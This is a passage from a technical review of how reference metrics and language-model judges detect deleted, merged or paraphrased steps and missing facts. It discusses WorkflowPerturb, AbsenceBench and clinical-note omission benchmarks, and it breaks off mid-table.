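The judge also could not have matched the target scores consistently. Targets of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 correspond to grades of 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, each halfway between two available grades. A judge that follows the rubric gives at most 0.80 to a workflow with any step missing, and 0.40 to one with several key steps missing.

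### A steep fall and then a plateau

The next table compares the rubric with the average scores that Kanda and colleagues report.

| | 10% nominal | 30% nominal | 50% nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps deleted from a six-step workflow | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score the rubric suggests after deletion | 0.80 or 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Judge's score after deletion | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Judge's score after merging | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
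| Judge's score after paraphrase | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If an undamaged workflow scores 1.00, the first missing step accounts for more than half of the total drop in score under deletion. The score drops by 0.36 up to the 10% level, by another 0.28 up to the 30% level, and by only 0.04 after that. The published slopes for the last two intervals are 1.38 and 0.21. Recalculating them with the actual deletion rates gives about 1.3 and 0.2, so the uneven spacing of the deletion levels, which distorted the slopes for BLEU and GLEU, makes little difference here.

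The standard deviations help explain the plateau, because they suggest that the judge gave a 2 or a 1 to nearly every workflow with more than one missing step. At the 30% level, the average grade is 1.8 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, exactly what would result if 80% of the workflows got a 2 and the rest got a 1. At the 50% level, a split of 60% and 40% between the same two grades fits the figures almost as well. Other combinations are possible, but a standard deviation this small leaves little room for higher grades. The heavier deletions apparently moved only about a fifth of the workflows from a 2 to a 1.

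At the 10% level the grades vary much more, with a standard deviation of about one grade, although nearly every workflow has lost exactly one step. The judge must have given some of these workflows a 2 or less, because a mix of only 3s and 4s averaging 3.2 would have a standard deviation of 0.4. GPT-4o may have given lower grades when the missing step was essential, or it may have graded erratically. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the importance of each deleted step and checking whether the grades are lower for the steps rated more important.

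Paraphrasing barely affects the score, as it should. This is the judge's clearest advantage over the step-matching metrics, but the test was easy. GPT-4o graded the paraphrases and had also written most of them, so it was likely to rate its own rewordings as faithful. Paraphrases by people or another model would be a harder test.

Merging lowers the score almost as much as deletion does. The judge may, like Chain F1, match a joined step to only one of its originals and count the other as missing. The rubric doesn't mention merging, so a judge that matched the joined step to both originals could give full marks. GPT-4o also condensed some steps when it merged them, so part of the penalty may be for lost detail. Whether the penalty is an error depends on what score merged steps should get, which is disputed. A team can't tell from a score of 0.65 whether an action is gone or has only moved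 to another line, though the judge's written justification might show which.

### The scale or the model

The average scores are compatible with two obvious explanations for the plateau. GPT-4o may have detected every missing step but had no suitable lower grade to give, or it may have stopped tracking omissions once a workflow was clearly incomplete.

The results for long workflows weakly support the first explanation. Any workflow with 16 or more steps loses at least two steps at the 10% level, so under the rubric its score should start close to the plateau and have little further to fall. The judge's sensitivity to deletion is only 0.32 for these workflows, compared with 0.78 for those with five to seven steps. But there are only 22 of these long workflows, which Kanda and colleagues consider too few for a reliable estimate, and the difference is much smaller under merging (0.55 compared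 with 0.67).

Counting the missing steps that GPT-4o identifies would be a better test. The prompt already tells it to identify them, so researchers could extract the count from its saved reasoning or ask for it directly. If the count for six-step workflows rises from one to two to three while the grade stays at 2, the scale is responsible for the flat grade. If the count levels off too, GPT-4o is failing to detect some of the missing steps.

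A third possibility is that the model reads well and the scale has enough grades, but the model doesn't use them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a case of this when they replaced one version of the open-weight model Mistral-Small with the next. The new version gave 93% of 300 machine-learning research proposals the same score. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, by 0.55 standard deviations. The old version had listed fewer in the flawed proposals (−0.27 standard deviations). Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the new version's scores. These judges had a rubric but no reference, so the case doesn't explain GPT-4o's plateau, but it does show that a judge can identify faults that its grade doesn't reflect.

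The other experiment is to give the judge a finer scale, perhaps with a grade for every tenth of the steps missing. If the scores then spread out, the old scale was too coarse. If they still bunch together, the cause remains unclear, because models often use only part of the scale they are given. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5. It scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so about 42% were ties.

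Adding more grades to a scale can also make a judge worse. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that judges agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. Counting the missing steps avoids this problem because the count has a definite meaning and anyone can check it.

### Counting claims instead of choosing a grade

*Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), a 2025 paper by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, describes an experiment at EURECOM, a French research institute, that compared the two approaches directly. The researchers took 100 questions with long reference answers. For each answer, they produced a faithful paraphrase and four versions with more and more altered facts, such as a wrong date or country. Six open-weight models then graded every version from 1 to 5 with the reference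 answer in the prompt.

The alternative was a factual-correctness pipeline. A language model splits the candidate and the reference into claims, and a second stage checks whether each claim in one text follows from the other text. The pipeline then computes precision, recall and F1 from the counts, so no model chooses an overall grade.

The judges' scores correlated with the level of damage at between −0.62 and −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall. A pipeline running on GPT-4o-mini reached −0.87. The most informative comparison uses Llama 3.3 70B in both roles. It reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 as the claim-splitter in a pipeline where a smaller specialized model checked the claims. Some of the improvement may come from that second model, but the result suggests that a judge's final grade can lose information about the amount of damage.

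This rubric has a similar weakness to WorkflowPerturb's. It separates grades 3, 2 and 1 largely by whether the answer contains "some", "multiple" or "many" inaccuracies, and these words have no fixed order of size. The comparison also somewhat favours methods that count correct claims. Gharsallah and colleagues spread the altered facts roughly evenly over the four levels, so such a method should produce a nearly straight line, but a straight line may not be right if some errors matter far more than others. They also altered facts instead of deleting them, so the result applies only indirectly to missing steps.

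### How far the size of a drop depends on the judge

Another judge would probably give a workflow missing one step a different average score from GPT-4o's 0.64. In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) replaced real names and other details in news summaries with fictional ones, and had five language models rate the summaries before and after the change. All five lowered their ratings, but Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen went from high to moderate, while GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna went from moderate to much lower.

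Wang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the drop and measure how reliably it occurs. In their benchmark, a judge rates 100 original texts and 100 damaged copies separately, without the original as a reference. A statistical test gives the probability p of seeing such a consistent drop if the damage had no effect, and the discernment score is

D = log₀.₀₅(p).

A p of 0.05 gives a D of 1, and a p of 0.0025 gives a D of 2. Most of the models averaged above 1 on most tasks, but on summaries of scientific articles only GPT-4 Turbo stayed above 1 for every kind of damage.

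This measure can compare judges that use the rating scale differently, but it can't detect a plateau. A judge that gives 5 to every original and 3 to every damaged text, however badly damaged, would get an excellent D at both levels of severity. So would a judge that lowered its rating of every damaged text by only a hundredth of a point. The benchmark also has few examples of the kind of deletion that matters for workflows. It removes individual characters and, in translations of about 70 words, a run of 5 or 25 words.

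The drop in score varies just as widely among more recent models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five judges score the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach, including 35 that broke off before the end. For following instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored these answers an average of 0.684 lower than the 365 complete answers from the same two test conditions, while Granite-4.2-30B scored them only 0.171 lower. A team that changed judges but kept its alarm threshold could therefore get very different alarms.

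All five judges also reported more hallucinations (invented statements) in the truncated answers. Cutting an answer short doesn't add false statements, so the judges may have let one fault affect their grades for another. But every truncated answer came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose answers may have been worse in other ways too.

These differences limit what WorkflowPerturb's results can show about judges in general. Kanda and colleagues tested one model, from 2024, with one prompt, and most of their workflows have five to seven steps. A newer model might count missing steps more carefully, but it would still have no suitable grade for a fourth missing step unless the rubric also changed.

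### Length preference

Some judges prefer longer texts whatever they contain. Like a metric that only counts words, such a judge would appear to detect missing steps.

Suppose a judge's score depends on content with weight a and length with weight b. Deleting a share d of the text lowers the score by (a + b) × d, so a deletion test can't separate the two weights. Replacing the deleted part with equally long filler lowers the score by a × d, and adding filler of that length to an intact text raises it by b × d. In the tea example, a judge that measured only length would give the text without step 4 a score of 0.83, or 1.00 with "enjoy your cup of tea" added, while a judge that measured only completeness would give 0.83 both times.

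*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) ran all three tests on peer reviews of 300 research papers. The judge, GPT-4o, graded the reviews on qualities such as coverage and constructiveness. The table shows the change in the average score it gave, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.290 |
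| Every other sentence deleted, then gaps filled by GPT-4o | −0.417 |
| Meaningless sentences added to the intact review | +0.105 |

Scores recovered about two-thirds of the loss when GPT-4o filled the gaps, even though it could only guess at the deleted sentences. Padding the intact reviews helped less than it should have if only length mattered. The added sentences may have been shorter than the deleted ones, but coherence probably matters too. A review with every other sentence missing reads badly, and GPT-4o's additions made it fluent again. The same judge also rated fictitious reviews 0.715 standard deviations higher than real ones, although the model that wrote them had seen only the paper's abstract. A large drop in score after deletion is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sensitive to the missing information.

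*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates the effect of length from that of completeness more cleanly by testing five judges on two kinds of pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 25, one answer was cut short. An unbiased judge should call the expanded pairs ties and prefer the complete answer in the others. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs.

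The judges differed sharply on the expanded pairs. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, which gave +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A test with truncated answers alone would have made Llama and GPT-4o look about equally sound. Reading these figures as bias assumes that the expansions added nothing useful, since a reader who wanted a fuller explanation could fairly prefer the longer answer.

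Claude's negative score matters for the design of padding tests. If a tester pads only the worse answer, a judge biased against padding will look perfect, because its bias favors the correct verdict. *BabelJudge*, the small study by KC, has this limitation, since its padded texts, which repeat material from the original, are always the wrong choice. Qwen2.5-7B chose them in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). The test was also mild, because by the printed formula both strengths of padding add just one repeated sentence. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded the worse answer in one set of 500 comparisons and the better answer in another, which can expose a preference in either direction.

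Lukassen and colleagues also allow for verdicts that change by chance. They send each original prompt twice and calculate

excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by simple repetition.

*Judge Reliability Harness* shows why this correction is needed. On ten student essays graded from 1 to 6, four judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of exact duplicates, so their low rates on longer rewrites (42.5%) and shorter ones (47.5%) don't by themselves show that length affected the grades. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests with mostly yes-or-no grading, the rates were 83.3% for duplicates, 65.0% for longer rewrites and 72.5% for shorter ones, so length may have had a real effect there. With ten texts per test, none of these differences is reliable. The percentages also don't show whether the longer versions got higher or lower grades.

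Estimates of length preference vary greatly with the method, so a low figure from one test may not hold for a different task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on one set of chatbot answers, and warned against generalizing from that setting. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared judges with human annotators. When the annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini had the strongest length preference in both studies, but its bias was only 0.010 in the first, while in the second it favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did.

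Length preference probably doesn't explain much of the judge's behaviour in WorkflowPerturb. Between the 30% and 50% levels, the workflows shrink from 63% to 46% of their original step count, but the score barely changes. A judge reacting to length should have kept lowering it. GPT-4o was also close to neutral on length in Soumik's test. But WorkflowPerturb has no padded workflows, so its results can't confirm that length preference plays only a small part.

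Anyone who restores the word count after a deletion should lengthen the surviving steps instead of inserting new ones. The rubric penalizes extra steps, so a filler step such as "enjoy your cup of tea" could lower the grade for a reason unrelated to length.

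## Judges that see only the source

A source-based judge receives an output and its source material, such as a clinical note and the transcript of the consultation, but no approved answer for comparison. Systems in daily use usually have to be judged this way, because nobody has written an approved note for a consultation that has just ended.

Suppose a friend explains over the phone how to make tea, and a program writes down the steps. If the program adds "stir in some salt", the judge can look for that line in the transcript of the call. If the program leaves out pouring the water, every line it wrote is still correct, so the judge must work out which steps should be there and then notice that one is missing.

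### Finding deleted lines

Language models can miss a deletion even when the prompt includes the deleted text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The benchmark scored answers with F1, which penalizes both overlooked and wrongly listed lines. A simple program that compares the two texts could solve every task.

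The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. GPT-4o, the judge in WorkflowPerturb, averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

Models found insertions much more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter, the three models they retested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. With deletions, the same models had averaged 45.5% and 32.0%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a line from a novel stands out in a code change, and inserting plausible lines of code would have been a fairer test.

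The researchers base their explanation on attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one part of a text to another. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with the key of every token it can attend to, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so there is no key at the gap for a query to match.

To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help a human proofreader just as much. Markers can't help a source-based judge, since anyone able to place them would already know what was missing.

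Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long run of missing lines is easier to copy out than scattered ones. Some of the effect may be arithmetic, because ten wrongly listed lines reduce precision far more when five lines are missing than when 50 are. This is a problem for anyone checking procedures, because people are also most likely to overlook a single missing step.

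All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* has no newer ones at the top. Current models may do considerably better, but a higher detection rate alone wouldn't prove it, as a related experiment shows. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong item added and some with correct items removed. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a frontier model the ratio was only about 1.5, but that model also proposed additions to lists that were already complete, and it did so at a rate statistically indistinguishable from its detection rate for omissions. It was more willing to add items than the smaller models were, but there was no clear evidence that it was better at finding the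 missing ones.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested judges on a more realistic task, checking a clinical note against the transcript of a consultation. Each of their 500 pairs has a sound note and a copy with one error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main evaluation uses 495 of the pairs (293 of them omissions) and 112 sound notes. The consultations are all acted or invented, so the pairs contain no patient data.

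Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. One of the judges in the study is Composo's production judge, and the researchers also designed the main method they recommend. But they reported poor results for the production judge, and released their prompts and benchmark judgements for others to check.

Their first measure is paired discrimination. A judge grades both notes in a pair separately, and

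paired discrimination = share of pairs where the damaged note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

A judge that always orders the pair correctly gets 1. One that guesses, or gives every note the same grade, gets 0.5.

The researchers built eight judges by combining three two-way choices. The prompt covers either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports what the note contains) or completeness as well. The judge gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and does so either once or eight times. All eight judges used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge flagged single notes with and without an omission.

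| What the judge checks | Answer | Calls | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
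| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination is between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The judges in the upper four rows check only faithfulness, so they have no reason to penalize a missing fact. The lower four rows are better evidence that judges miss omissions, because those judges were explicitly told to look for missing information. The best of them still tied on 41% of the omission pairs and preferred the damaged note in about 16%.

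Paired discrimination also overstates how well a judge would work in normal use, where there is no sound copy to compare with. For single notes, the detection rate has to be well above the false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues call a judge usable if the difference between these rates is larger than chance would produce and the judge flags no more than 10% of sound notes. None of the eight judges meets both criteria. The two yes-or-no judges that checked completeness caught about 40% of the omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the sound notes.

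The best of the eight did somewhat better on important facts, with a paired discrimination of 0.683 for critical omissions, 0.586 for supporting ones and 0.568 for peripheral ones. Discrimination varied slightly more with how much of the fact remained in the note, from 0.690 when it was completely gone to 0.607 when a fragment survived and 0.526 when the note stated it in full elsewhere.

The researchers built the pairs with added or altered facts at an earlier stage than most of the omission pairs, so differences in construction could have contributed to the gap. They probably aren't the main cause, because the best judge also scored 0.827 on errors that physicians had labelled for a separate dataset, MEDEC. The omissions have no comparable outside check.

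### Remedies that didn't work

Three attempted remedies in the table raised paired discrimination on omissions. Asking about completeness added about 0.05 on average, asking for a score instead of a yes or no also added about 0.05, and asking eight times added about 0.04. But detection and false alarms mostly rose or fell together, as happens when a judge becomes more or less willing to flag notes without getting better at telling them apart.

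Rewording the prompt worked slightly better. Composo's production judge had been instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting this instruction didn't help, and paired discrimination went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised discrimination to 0.556 and detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Even then, the judge missed about three-quarters of the omissions and flagged too many sound notes to be usable.

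Fox and colleagues also tried optimising prompts automatically with GEPA, in which a language model reads a judge's mistakes, rewrites its prompt, and keeps the versions that score better. In their most careful search, a new prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but was 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 consultations not used in the search. The best new prompt for judging whole notes gained 0.4 points on those 47, but repeated runs of the old prompt varied by about 6 points in either direction.

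### Checking one fact at a time

The largest improvement came from replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Each closed question gives the judge something definite to look for. The researchers built a pipeline that works as follows:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. The list averages about 39 facts.
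2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note, and the second model rechecks those marked absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The final step, combining the verdicts, greatly affects how many omissions are caught. On the 47 untouched consultations, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same verdicts into a coverage score and applying a threshold caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among 38 lowers the average by less than 0.03. Sound notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. Chain F1 has the same weakness on long procedures.

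The other working method came from an early GEPA search. The winning prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one in a single call. With reasoning switched off, the judge flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of sound ones, so its flags were useless for telling them apart. With a large reasoning budget, it gave nearly all sound notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the judge three times per note and took the majority verdict.

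| | Pipeline | Single-call prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Omissions detected when the fact is restated elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |
| Cost per call or pipeline run | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods still miss most omissions. The pipeline missed 221 of the 293, and the single-call prompt missed 185. If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the pipeline would flag 49 of them along with 21 complete notes, and 151 of the 930 notes it passed would be incomplete. A pass would therefore lower the chance of an omission only from 20% to 16%, or to 14% with the single-call prompt. This makes a pass weak evidence that a note is complete, though a flag is useful evidence that something is missing. People may not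 do much better. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and a similar share of other errors.

Both methods failed to catch deleted facts that were restated elsewhere in the note, which the researchers call an open problem. Whether a judge should flag these notes is debatable. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the surviving statement is under a different heading from the deleted one, so a doctor who reads only the examination section could miss it. However, under the checking instruction printed for a simpler version of the pipeline, a fact counts as present even if it appears in an unexpected section. If the full version has a similar instruction, flagging none of the 57 is correct. To catch them, the judge would have to check whether each fact is in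 the section where it belongs.

The pipeline is also poor at finding invented statements, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list. On added or altered facts, its coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single-call prompt. The pipeline therefore needs a faithfulness judge alongside it.

### The list, the reasoning and the model

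Fact-by-fact checking changes several things at once. Fox and colleagues separated some of them on the 47 untouched consultations, and the table shows paired discrimination on omissions for those consultations.

| Judge | Reasoning off | High reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the pipeline's fact list in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| The single-call prompt that lists and checks facts | 0.546 | 0.669 |
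| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

With reasoning off, adding the list closes about 30% of the gap between the plain judge and the judge that returns separate verdicts. The rest appears to come from returning separate verdicts. Even with the list, the judge that returned one score used only four different values across 198 notes, much as GPT-4o's grades clustered in WorkflowPerturb.

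The researchers consider it significant that two independently developed methods both list facts and check them. The table supports this view for the pipeline but much less for the single-call prompt. With the same reasoning budget, a plain judge not told to list facts scored 0.670, and the single-call prompt scored 0.669. The prompt's advantage may be that it consistently gives sound notes a 10, but the researchers didn't test whether the plain judge does the same. Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered facts, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close.

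Results from a second model raise further doubts about how much the fact list matters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on two of the eight designs, showed the same gap, with 0.951 and 0.961 for added or altered facts and 0.551 and 0.683 for omissions. But in the design that asks once for a score covering completeness, Gemini detected 19.9% of omissions with a 2.1% false-alarm rate, while GPT-5.4 detected 4.7% with a 5.7% rate. By the researchers' own standard, that makes Gemini usable without a fact list. Flagging every score below 10 raised its detection rate to 44.9% and its false-alarm rate to 9.6%. Both rates are higher than those of either recommended method.

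Fox and colleagues caution that this threshold might not work on other notes, but the same is true of their single-call prompt. Gemini's reasoning could not be fully switched off, so the improvement may come from the model or from the small amount of reasoning that remained. On the untouched consultations, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions when Gemini ran its checks, while Gemini's plain judge caught 16.5%, both with a 2.1% false-alarm rate. The pipeline's lead was smaller than with GPT-5.4.

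The test may also be circular. The researchers made their omissions by listing a transcript's facts and deleting one from the note, and the pipeline looks for omissions by listing facts and checking each one. They respond that a cruder recipe with its own prompts scored 0.801 on the same pairs. This shows that the result doesn't depend on shared wording, but that recipe also lists facts, so the benchmark may still favor this approach over others. A physician who didn't know which judge had given which answer sided with the pipeline in all ten disagreements he reviewed, but he was Fox, who was not independent of the study. The most useful independent evidence comes from real notes.

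### Thresholds on real notes

Fox and colleagues ran three of their judges on 261 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. A separate panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found no fault in the other 174. The researchers kept each judge's threshold from the benchmark.

| Judge | Detection on the benchmark | False alarms on the benchmark | Detection on real notes | False alarms on real notes |
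|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single-call prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

False alarms rose about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single-call prompt, putting both far above the 10% limit. This is probably because real notes, unlike the benchmark's sound notes, rarely contain every fact on their lists. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. Some of these false alarms may be correct, since the panel could have missed omissions in the 174 notes it cleared. The higher detection rates are also uncertain, because many of the 87 notes had other faults that could have lowered their scores.

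The single-call prompt worked better when it flagged scores below 8 instead of below 10, detecting 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same notes they used to measure them. At the original threshold, the prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital that switched products would need to set the threshold again.

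The pipeline's flags are easier to verify because each one identifies a specific fact. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a known omission, and in 34 of them it identified what appears to be the same omission the panel had found. The second figure is approximate because the matching relied on shared words. But nobody had planted these omissions, so the result is better evidence for fact-by-fact checking than any score on the constructed pairs.

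### What a reference adds

The judge in WorkflowPerturb is given the approved steps, so someone has already decided what belongs on its list. A judge that sees only the source must make that list itself. Choosing what belongs on it is harder than extracting facts, because a transcript doesn't show which facts a complete note must include. The cruder recipe found about 62 facts per transcript and flagged 98.7% of sound notes, because a good note leaves out much of what people say. When Fox and colleagues extended the pipeline's rule from critical facts to supporting ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7%.

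Having a reference doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it well. The models that Fu and colleagues tested overlooked deleted lines even with the complete original, although documents with hundreds of lines are much harder to compare than workflows with six steps. The experiment with the fact list also suggests that WorkflowPerturb's judge loses information when it reduces its step-by-step matching to a single grade. Asking for a verdict on each reference step would preserve the matching results, and it would take little extra work because the list of steps already exists.

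The reference must also be complete. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public datasets with their transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. No human confirmed these counts, so they may be too high. More than half of the discrepancies in the first dataset were facts missing from the notes. A judge that uses such a note as its standard will give full marks to an output that leaves out the same facts.

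## Comparing the metrics on the same damaged texts

WorkflowPerturb applies every metric to the same damaged workflows and the same references, so differences between the results come from the metrics, not the texts. Kanda and colleagues use these results to calculate how fast each metric's average score falls, then set thresholds below which a score should trigger an alarm. The averages are poor predictors of how well the alarms work on single workflows.

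### One number for each metric

Kanda and colleagues define sensitivity as the average of two slopes. If s₁₀, s₃₀ and s₅₀ are a metric's average scores at the three nominal rates, then

sensitivity = ½ × [(s₁₀ − s₃₀)/0.20 + (s₃₀ − s₅₀)/0.20].

The middle score appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels and leaves

sensitivity = 2.5 × (s₁₀ − s₅₀).

A metric that matched the target scores exactly would have a sensitivity of 2.5 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 1 for deletion and merging, and 0 for paraphrase. The table shows the published values, with the two slopes in brackets.

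| Metric | Deletion | Merging | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.72 (0.71, 0.74) | 1.04 (1.00, 1.08) | 0.29 (0.27, 0.30) |
| Chain F1 | 0.72 (0.71, 0.74) | 1.04 (1.01, 1.07) | 0.29 (0.28, 0.30) |
| BLEU | 1.23 (1.33, 1.14) | 0.88 (0.80, 0.95) | 0.88 (0.97, 0.80) |
| GLEU | 0.96 (1.08, 0.84) | 0.84 (0.79, 0.88) | 0.84 (0.93, 0.76) |
| BERTScore | 0.24 (0.67, −0.20) | 0.23 (0.25, 0.20) | 0.39 (0.40, 0.38) |
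| Kendall's tau | 0.94 (1.02, 0.86) | 1.42 (1.43, 1.41) | 0.02 (0.03, 0.02) |
| Language-model judge | 0.80 (1.38, 0.21) | 0.70 (1.16, 0.24) | −0.03 (−0.03, −0.03) |

The judge's score for deletion falls steeply and then plateaus, with slopes of 1.38 and 0.21, but its single figure of 0.80 could be mistaken for a steady response slightly weaker than the ideal. BERTScore falls and then rises, and the two changes partly cancel in its figure of 0.24. Kanda and colleagues point out this cancellation and publish the separate slopes for this reason.

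Rounding the step counts distorts the separate slopes but has little effect on the average. Between the mildest and heaviest deletions, the typical workflow loses a further 38.5% of its steps rather than the nominal 40%, so using the actual rates would raise each deletion sensitivity by only about 4%.

A larger problem is that even the two slopes leave out any loss before the 10% level. This is why BERTScore has the lowest sensitivity to merging in the table, even though only tau is further below 1.00 at the 50% level.

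### Why the slopes don't form a ranking

The slopes can't be compared directly across metrics, because each is measured in units of its metric's own scale. BLEU's slope for deletion is five times BERTScore's, but this doesn't show that BLEU is five times as sensitive. Tau can run from −1 to 1, while each call to the judge returns one of six grades. BERTScore's slopes also depend on a software setting. Without rescaling, its slope for paraphrase would be about 0.07 instead of 0.39. Kanda and colleagues write that rescaling doesn't affect the relative changes they are interested in. This is true when comparing BERTScore's drops with one another, but rescaling does change how they compare with another metric's.

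The metrics also start at different levels. At 10% deletion, the judge's average is 0.64 and Graph F1 is 0.90, so the judge's score has less room to fall. Two judges can differ in the same way. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation, found that different models used a 1–10 scale differently under identical scoring guidance.

Machine translation researchers have tried to solve this problem by relating each metric to human judgement. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used 6,530 pairs of translation systems to measure how large a score difference had to be before people usually agreed with the metric about which system was better. For 80% agreement, the difference had to be 2.34 points on BLEU (here on a scale of 0 to 100) but only 0.56 on COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings. Rescaling the scores would not make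 the two metrics equivalent, because BLEU never reached 90% agreement however large the difference. Agreement also depended on which systems were compared. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched human opinion about 90% of the time between versions of one system, but only about 55% of the time between unrelated systems. WorkflowPerturb has no human ratings of severity, so nobody can convert its slopes this way.

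The cheaper solution is to divide each drop by the spread of the scores. Xu and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of peer reviews, using the standardized mean difference

d = (μ′ − μ) / √((σ′² + σ²)/2),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation before the edit, and μ′ and σ′ are those after it. The next table applies the formula to WorkflowPerturb's published means and standard deviations, comparing the 10% level with the 50% level. The signs are reversed so that a larger number means a bigger fall.

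| Metric | Deletion | Merging | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
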